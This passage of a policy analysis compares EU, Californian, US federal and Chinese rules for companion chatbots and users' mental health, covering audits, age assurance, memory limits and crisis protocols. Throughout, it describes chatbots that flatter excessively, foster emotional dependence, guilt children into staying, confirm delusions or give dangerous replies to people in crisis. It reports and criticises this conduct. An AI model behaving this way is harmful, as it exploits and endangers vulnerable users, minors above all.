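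Providers would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. They would have to assess risks before launch and monitor the system afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring.

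According to Roeingh, another rule covers chatbots embedded in social networks, video platforms and games. The provider may not activate them automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and opting out must be easy. Meta could therefore not put its assistant at the top of a teenager's Instagram messages, but this rule would not protect a girl who downloaded Replika herself. Several news reports, including *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), describe the rule in less detail, as switching off AI companions for minors by default.

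According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, providers would owe these duties to every user whom age assurance had not shown to be an adult. Age assurance includes strict verification as well as looser methods, such as estimating age from behaviour or card details. An adult who refused age assurance might therefore get the minors' version of a chatbot, which would lack memory. Some adults would welcome that, but others would have to give up either privacy or a useful function. In *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026), Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the EU should make platforms prove they are safe instead of making everyone prove their age, though he was speaking mainly of the social media rules.

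### No minimum age for chatbots

The KIDS Act would bar children under 13 from having accounts on social networks and many video platforms, allow 13- and 14-year-olds only a limited account that a parent supervises, and let teenagers open their own from 15. Children under 13 could still use chatbots if a parent enabled and controlled access. Members of the European Parliament had wanted stricter rules, with a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media unless parents agreed to earlier access, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Parliament adopted its resolution on minors by 483 votes to 82 in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025), but the resolution has no legal force.

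*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 16% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds surveyed regularly used AI companions, although most such services don't admit children under 13. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. YouGov surveyed 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in June 2026 for the think tank interface.

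The survey also gives reasons to doubt that parents can supervise their children's AI use. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but according to parents, only 26% did. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use. It is odd that the Commission now relies on parental controls to protect the youngest chatbot users, since it doubted that TikTok's parental controls would work.

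It is harder to say whether chatbots should have a minimum age. Half of regular AI companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the young people surveyed. Galissaire points out that this may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out a companion. A ban would also take the chatbot away from a 12-year-old who uses it for help with fractions. Galissaire accepts that social media and chatbots may need different rules but wants evidence for the difference, which the survey doesn't provide in either direction.

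### Testing for emotional dependence

Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. He imagines a companion chatbot that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message is harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of people. There is no agreed point at which attachment becomes dependence, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

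The lack of an agreed measure is the easier problem. The four-week trial of ChatGPT and OpenAI's own estimates each used a measure, and regulators could set a common one, with a threshold, without waiting for psychologists to agree. The threshold would not have to mark the point at which every user is harmed, just as the legal alcohol limit for drivers does not mark the point at which every driver becomes dangerous. Without a common measure, each company would choose its own, as very large platforms have done with their audit benchmarks.

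A more serious difficulty is that dependence develops slowly, but Article 14 covers features and behaviours that are likely to cause it, so nobody has to wait for a child to become dependent. Many of these features and behaviours show up quickly. Roeingh's examples include a chatbot that claims nobody could replace it, acts hurt when a child says goodbye, or comes between the child and other people. A tester playing a 12-year-old could say goodbye 200 times, after short and long conversations, and count how often the chatbot tried to make her stay. Weilnhammer and colleagues have already run similar tests with simulated adults who were insecurely attached and wanted closeness.

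Such a test shows what the chatbot does, but not which behaviours create dependence, and these are hard to guess. In the four-week trial, people who used the emotionally engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who used text. A provider could therefore remove everything that seems too warm and still miss the cause, which might be that the chatbot is always available and never disagrees.

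A company can't run a year-long trial on children before every launch, but it could release a new feature to a small share of teenagers first, ask them every month about their friends, sleep and mood, and compare their answers with those of teenagers without it. This would count as monitoring, so the exemption for micro and small companies matters. A companion-app company with 30 employees would have to assess the risk before launch, when dependence is hardest to see, but would not have to check for it six months later. Smaller companies need a cheaper form of monitoring, such as a short standard questionnaire, more than they need an exemption.

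Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14, which does not expressly mention how companies train their models, although training can produce agreeable and human-like replies. The gap may be smaller than he suggests. The duty covers "system behaviors" whatever their cause, so if training leads a model to give children clingy replies, the provider has to stop them, by retraining the model if necessary. But naming training in the article would help a regulator demand training records.

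### Memory and the safety exception

The rule on memory in Article 14(1)(b) goes much further than Article 38 of the DSA, which requires only an option without profiling and probably doesn't apply to most conversations. According to Roeingh, Recital 32 of the proposal justifies the rule on the grounds that memory lets a system build up sensitive information about a child and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction.

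The experiments on memory and sycophancy support the second reason for some models but not all. The safety exception addresses the objection that a chatbot without memory would not know that a boy had talked about suicide the night before. OpenAI's temporary "safety summaries" are close to what the proposal seems to allow.

The exception will be difficult to apply, because a warning sign is often clear only in hindsight. A boy might tell a chatbot on Monday that he has given away his games console, and on Thursday that he is finally at peace. If the chatbot did not store the first message because it did not seem to signal danger, it cannot connect the two. But if it stores everything in case it matters later, the rule does little to protect his privacy. The provider could store the messages separately and let only a safety system read them, so that the chatbot could not use his secrets to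 seem like a closer friend.

### Who would check

Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, says the KIDS Act reverses the burden of proof, so that platforms must show their services are safe by design. For chatbots, fulfilling this promise depends on who examines the provider's assessment, because a company that writes its own assessment and files it away has not shown anyone that its service is safe.

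Smalley, citing the Commission's press release, reports that "very large" providers would submit a compliance plan to the Commission and undergo an outside audit. The Commission would review the auditor's report and could ask the company to fix any deficiencies. LaCasse writes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that "all platforms" would have to do this, but also ties the safety requirements to very large online platforms under the DSA. Smalley's version is more likely to be right, because auditing every small game and chatbot would be very expensive.

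If so, Character.AI and Replika would have to follow the design rules but probably wouldn't face an outside audit. Whether ChatGPT would face one would depend on the exact wording, because it is designated as a search engine, not a platform. The Parliament and the member states could remove this doubt by naming search engines and chatbots in the audit provision.

Galissaire explains that the DSA's enforcement system would cover social media, video platforms, most games and app stores, while the AI Act's would cover chatbots. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, so a national authority would usually supervise a companion app built on another company's model, and it may have little experience with mental health.

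ChatGPT would come under both systems. If it encouraged a 15-year-old to rely on it instead of her friends, Commission staff could treat this as a poorly mitigated systemic risk under the DSA, and the AI Office as a breach of Article 14. The proposal calls on the authorities to coordinate. The industry group CCIA Europe complains, with some justification, of duplication, though OpenAI could presumably use much of the same testing for both.

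The KIDS Act would also be faster if the Commission keeps its promise to finish investigations within 90 days. Its quickest case under the DSA, TikTok Lite, took 105 days. Ninety days may be enough to establish that a company made no assessment or ignored an obvious behaviour of its chatbot. But in that time the Commission could hardly settle a dispute over whether a chatbot's manner makes teenagers dependent, unless the company had already collected the data. The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide turnover, as under the DSA.

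### Addictive design and the off switch

The KIDS Act protects only minors and adults who do not prove their age. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would be part of consumer law, which protects people of every age. The Commission proposed it together with a directive to simplify existing rules (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*).

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says the two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU law. The DSA mentions behavioural addiction only in its recitals.

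In the KIDS Act, Article 9 gives the term its content for social networks and video platforms. Providers may not design or operate them in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists the features it names:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
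- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose benefits

A regulator would only need to show that addiction in children is a likely effect, not that the company intended it or that any child became addicted. Notifications and rewards for daily visits have close equivalents in companion apps, such as a message from a character saying it has been waiting. Autoplay and endless feeds have no close equivalent, because a chatbot normally writes only after the user has written. The nearest might be ending every reply with a question, so that no conversation reaches a natural end.

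The Digital Fairness Act combines rules on addictive design with an off switch for such features. The Commission was already considering the idea in early 2025, when Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, the head of its consumer law unit, described "a real possibility" for users to turn such features off, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Officials were also considering disabling the features by default and banning especially harmful ones aimed at children.

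An off switch requires users to act, and few may do so, judging by how rarely minors used the safety tools on TikTok and Meta's services. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), written before the proposal, asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money stay off until the user turns them on. EDRi also wanted the law to presume that addictive design is unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop or uses emotional profiling.

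EDRi's test would suit chatbots better than a list of features, because a chatbot that detects loneliness and becomes more affectionate is using emotional profiling even if it has no feed or autoplay. Whether the Digital Fairness Act covers this behaviour depends on how broadly regulators and courts interpret "addictive design". If they look only at interface features, the Act will cover a companion app's notifications and daily rewards but not the conversation itself.

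Even under a broad reading, users could not switch off every problem. A company can offer a setting that stops its chatbot from sending messages first or claiming to have feelings, but to remove sycophancy that a model learned in training, it would have to offer a different model. A user who believes that his chatbot loves him also has little reason to look for such a setting, and using it may feel like ending a relationship.

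In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that has to let users turn off one feature will have a reason to make the others more engaging. A general duty not to encourage compulsive use would be harder to evade, but also harder to enforce against a chatbot, because many of the harms occur in private conversations and affect some users far more than others.

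### The four laws compared

The table shows how the three laws would add to the DSA for chatbots. The last two columns describe proposals.

| | DSA | AI Act | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force, with some dates postponed | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Proposed 11 November 2026 |
| Which chatbots | ChatGPT, and those inside very large services | All for the bans, the most capable models for systemic risk | Companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Depends on the reading of "addictive design" |
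| Which users | Everyone | Everyone | Minors, and adults whose age is not established | Consumers of every age |
| Main duty on mental health | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Avoid manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm | Avoid features likely to create emotional dependence | Limit addictive design and offer an off switch |
| Who checks | The company, a paid auditor and the Commission | National authorities and the AI Office | The same as for the AI Act, plus an auditor for very large providers | Presumably consumer authorities |
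| Vetted researchers' access to data | Yes | No | Only if the DSA also applies | Only if the DSA also applies |

The KIDS Act would make a large difference for a 14-year-old who uses Replika, because the DSA requires almost nothing of Replika. The KIDS Act would normally do nothing for a 40-year-old user, who would have the AI Act's ban, which applies only to significant harm, and perhaps an off switch.

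The proposals don't make the DSA unnecessary for ChatGPT either. Neither the KIDS Act nor the AI Act's bans would require OpenAI to assess suicidal crises or delusions among adults, and most of the people whose deaths were at issue in the first lawsuits against OpenAI were adults. The KIDS Act's clearest rule is about emotional dependence, but a chatbot can give someone in crisis a dangerous reply in their first conversation, before any attachment has formed. For adults in crisis, the DSA's risk assessment is still the most direct duty in EU law, and it applies only to ChatGPT and the chatbots inside other very large services.

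## California, the US Congress and China: laws made for companion chatbots

EU law does little for a suicidal adult who confides in Replika, because the DSA's full duties apply only to very large services. California and China have rules that also cover small companion apps, and a bill in the US Congress would require a yearly audit of every chatbot provider. All three define what a chatbot may and may not do far more precisely than the DSA does.

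### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Lawmakers may have meant something narrower, since the Legislature's official analysis, *SB 243*, contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with services marketed as companions, like Replika and Character.AI.

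Under SB 243, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. This duty protects adults as well as children. But the company only has to maintain a protocol, so a single dangerous reply would probably not prove a breach.

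SB 243 also has rules for users whom the company knows to be minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. These rules may cover very few minors if the company never asks about age.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online. A stronger version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required companies to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to have outside auditors check their systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped these requirements.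 The number of referrals alone will not show how many people in crisis a chatbot missed.

Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. A bereaved family could point to a specific missing safeguard instead of arguing that the whole chatbot was defective, but would still have to link the breach to the death. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim.

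### Adam's Law

A January 2026 ballot proposal, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), revived the idea of independent audits and would have made AI companies send the audit reports to the state. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law" (presumably named after Adam Raine), which now requires audits. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

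Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the children's protections. Only a parent can change these default settings for a child:

- no memory of earlier conversations, except for limited purposes such as safety
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
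- at most two hours a day

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in children, claiming to them that it has emotions, discouraging them from taking breaks, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The same duty covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so the law explicitly addresses sycophancy towards children. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

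Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law takes effect on 1 January that year and sets no later date for repealing SB 243's rules for minors. For six months, California therefore appears to have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that allows child users must assess the risk of several harms, including severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". That wording could leave out harm to more vulnerable children, because a reasonable child might be unaffected by a reply that deepens another child's delusion. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that tests with psychologically healthy users miss many dangerous replies. The qualification doesn't apply to physical harm, so companies must consider the risk of suicide even among unusually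 fragile children.

The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later, and audits then follow every two years. In April 2026 the bill still required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. A company also needs an audit before making a substantial change if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives it a reason to find no increase. Companies with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so many specialised companion apps will probably have no audit for years.

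The company pays the auditor, but the fee does not depend on the result, and the lead auditor certifies the findings under penalty of perjury. If a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027, a different version of the audit section applies, without its own independence rules. In both versions, the public sees only a high-level summary. The state's Attorney General receives a more detailed summary and can demand the full report for cause, but the report remains confidential.

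Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the forbidden replies, but not over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit.

### The SAFE KIDS Act

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (SAFE KIDS Act) in the U.S. Senate on 23 June 2026. The bill is unrelated to the EU's proposed KIDS Act. It covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, whatever its size or purpose, and treats users as children unless the company has established that they are adults.

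Companies would have to assess the risks to children before launching a chatbot or a materially different version of it, and every year. The harms include suicide and severe psychological harm, with eating disorders, depression and anxiety named as examples. The assessment would have to include data from actual use of the chatbot, not only published research.

The bill addresses two weaknesses of the DSA's audits, which lack benchmarks and rely on auditors who depend on their clients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would set standards for the auditors and their methods. Auditors would need experience in AI, child development and child safety. They would have to test the chatbot's replies through controlled accounts, try to provoke failures, and check whether safeguards work. Under the Senate text, they could not require access to children's real conversations,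 so they could find a dangerous reply more easily than learn how months of use had affected a child. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the FTC to write the audit standards.

The independence rule is strict but badly drafted. An auditor may not take money from any chatbot provider during the audit, or have done so in the previous three years. That would exclude EY, for example, which audited Google Search under the DSA. But each company must also pay for its own yearly audit. Read literally, the rule would stop auditors from accepting a fee while they work and, once they were paid, from auditing any chatbot company for three years. Congress could solve this by having the FTC collect a fee from the companies and pay the auditors.

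The company would send the audit report to the FTC within 90 days of the audit and publish a summary within another 90. The FTC would keep a public registry of short summaries and publish yearly findings about the whole industry, but the full reports would be confidential. The FTC could also let approved researchers use anonymised audit data if they do not identify any provider, so a researcher who found that some chatbots handle suicidal teenagers badly could not tell parents which ones.

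A company could use a comparable foreign audit if the FTC accepted it. OpenAI might offer its DSA audit, although a general opinion on systemic risk would hardly replace the specific tests in the bill. A company that failed to implement a required safeguard would owe $1,000 per violation per user, or $1 billion if the failure affected a million children.

One privacy rule could make chatbots less safe. Under it, companies could use data from the crisis protocol only to help that user, not to train AI or develop products. If a chatbot helped a boy write a farewell letter, the company might be unable to use that conversation to train the next model to refuse.

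The SAFE KIDS Act has made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 4855 (119th)* (2026) still showed it in committee in August, with no recorded activity. That month the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* listed four other measures on children's safety, including the CHATBOT Act, which Curtis and Schiff also sponsor. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Unless Congress passes the SAFE KIDS Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

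The CHATBOT Act relies more on parents than on auditors. As introduced, it would let parents limit a chatbot's memory and receive a full record of their child's conversations, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026). Some parents would discover a crisis in time, but a girl who knows her father can read her conversations may stop telling the chatbot about him.

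The FTC can already demand information from companies. In September 2025 it opened a study of companion chatbots and asked companies about safety testing, age restrictions, minors' access to companion features and use of personal information. The answers could show which tests companies already run, but the FTC is not known to have published any findings. The study also does not require companies to test anything they have ignored.

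### China's rules on emotional interaction

China published a draft regulation in December 2025 and the final *Interim Measures* on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version covers services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. It excludes work assistants, question-answering services and similar tools if they do not involve such interaction. A general assistant that someone consults every night about his loneliness could be either covered or excluded.

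Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that under China's rules, providers may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace human contact. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user of the time. If the user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

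China's crisis rules go further than California's. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must ask for that person's details when the user signs up. This applies to adults too, whereas ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is optional. Alerting a contact could save a man who lives alone, but it could also alert the husband a suicidal woman is trying to escape. The Chinese rules have no exception like the one in Adam's Law, which applies when telling a parent could put the child at serious risk.

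Providers of any size must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, add a relevant function or make a major technical change. They must also do one when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The DSA's threshold is 450 times the monthly figure. The assessment must cover how the provider recognises and handles crises, how long people use the service, and how old they are.

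The provider writes the assessment and sends it to the provincial branch of the internet regulator, which reviews these reports in writing every year. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the regulator can order a new assessment if the provider did not follow the rules, and can inspect its premises if necessary. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it, so a missing assessment can keep an app off the market without a long investigation.

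The reviewer does not depend on the provider for fees, but it is not independent of the government. The regulator also enforces the ban on chatbot content that conflicts with "socialist core values", so a provider must protect its users' mental health and censor their conversations under the same rules. The rules do not require anyone to publish the assessments, and outsiders cannot check which aim the regulator prioritizes.

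Fines are very low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed. The power to stop a service is a much stronger threat. Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for vague concepts and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They want the law to consider users' mental state as well, which would help depressed people who are neither children nor elderly.

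### The approaches side by side

| | DSA | California | SAFE KIDS Act (bill) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Designation, normally at 45 million monthly EU users | Ability to act as a companion, at any size | Open-ended conversation, at any size | Ongoing emotional interaction, at any size |
| Mental harm covered | Serious harm to well-being, and effects on public health | Suicide and self-harm for everyone, severe psychological harm for children | Suicide and severe psychological harm among children | Suicide and self-harm, dependence, manipulation, damage to relationships |
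| Prescribed measures | Few, since the company chooses | Crisis referrals for everyone; time limits, memory limits and forbidden replies for children | Crisis protocol, AI notice every 30 minutes, parental settings and forbidden replies | Crisis intervention, two-hour reminders and easy exit |
| Risk assessment | Yearly and before critical changes | Before new or substantially modified chatbots open to children | Yearly and before major changes | At launch, after major changes and at user thresholds |
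| Outside check | Yearly, by an auditor the company chooses and pays | Every two years, by a paid auditor | Yearly, by an auditor without recent industry income | Yearly, by the provincial regulator |
| Publication | Assessment and audit report, with redactions | Audit summary and number of crisis referrals | Audit summary and industry-wide findings | None required |
| Main sanctions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to $15,000 per affected child, and private suits | $1,000 or $10,000 per violation per user | Small fines and suspension of the service |

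Of these laws, the DSA has the strongest publication requirements but the weakest coverage of small services. Both American measures protect adults far less than children. If a verified adult told a companion app that he wanted to die, SB 243 would require a crisis referral, but most of the SAFE KIDS Act's protections would not apply to him.

### Fixed rules or an open-ended assessment?

A regulator can check many fixed rules in an afternoon. Someone can test California's session limit by opening a child's account and chatting for 61 minutes, and China's exit rule by saying goodbye and checking whether the chatbot lets them leave. Neither test requires a psychiatrist or proof that the design has made anyone ill. The Commission, by contrast, took almost two years to reach even preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. Fixed rules also make it clear to a small company what it has to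 build, and courts can apply them more easily, which may be why Adam's Law lets children sue over breaches of them but not over a poor assessment.

But lawmakers have to choose rules before they know much about what works. SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours, and China requires a reminder of the time every two hours. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a notice every 30 minutes reminding children that they are talking to an AI. There is little evidence for any of these intervals. A rule can also do harm in cases lawmakers did not consider. California's one-hour limit has no express exception for emergencies, and a girl could reach it just after she first admits that she wants to die. The company would have to work out how to end that session without leaving her alone.

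In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well. She objects to copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media laws, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her argument is weaker against rules that target what a chatbot itself says, such as required crisis referrals and bans on manipulative replies.

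Fixed rules also miss harms that lawmakers did not list. Adam's Law and the SAFE KIDS Act forbid many kinds of reply, but neither expressly forbids confirming a delusion. Several people have sued OpenAI over delusions. An assessment duty would cover delusions as a foreseeable risk, and the company could adapt its safeguards without waiting for a new law.

The weakness of a risk assessment is that the company writes it, and the Commission needed 19 months to fine Temu for a poor one. A few fixed rules, such as a duty to refer suicidal users to help, would limit the damage in the meantime because they would apply even if the company's assessment was poor.

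Some rules that look fixed still require judgement. A ban on "excessive" flattery, for example, depends on context, since a teenager who has just passed a difficult exam may deserve a lot of praise. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need many test conversations and a panel of raters, as an auditor would to judge a risk assessment.

California and the SAFE KIDS Act combine both methods, but their assessments cover only children. The DSA has the better assessment duty for adults, but it lacks a minimum standard that also applies to small apps. SB 243's crisis protocol would be a good model for such a standard, and China's exit rule would be easy to add. The time limits are less suitable for adults because their heavy use may be a symptom of distress.
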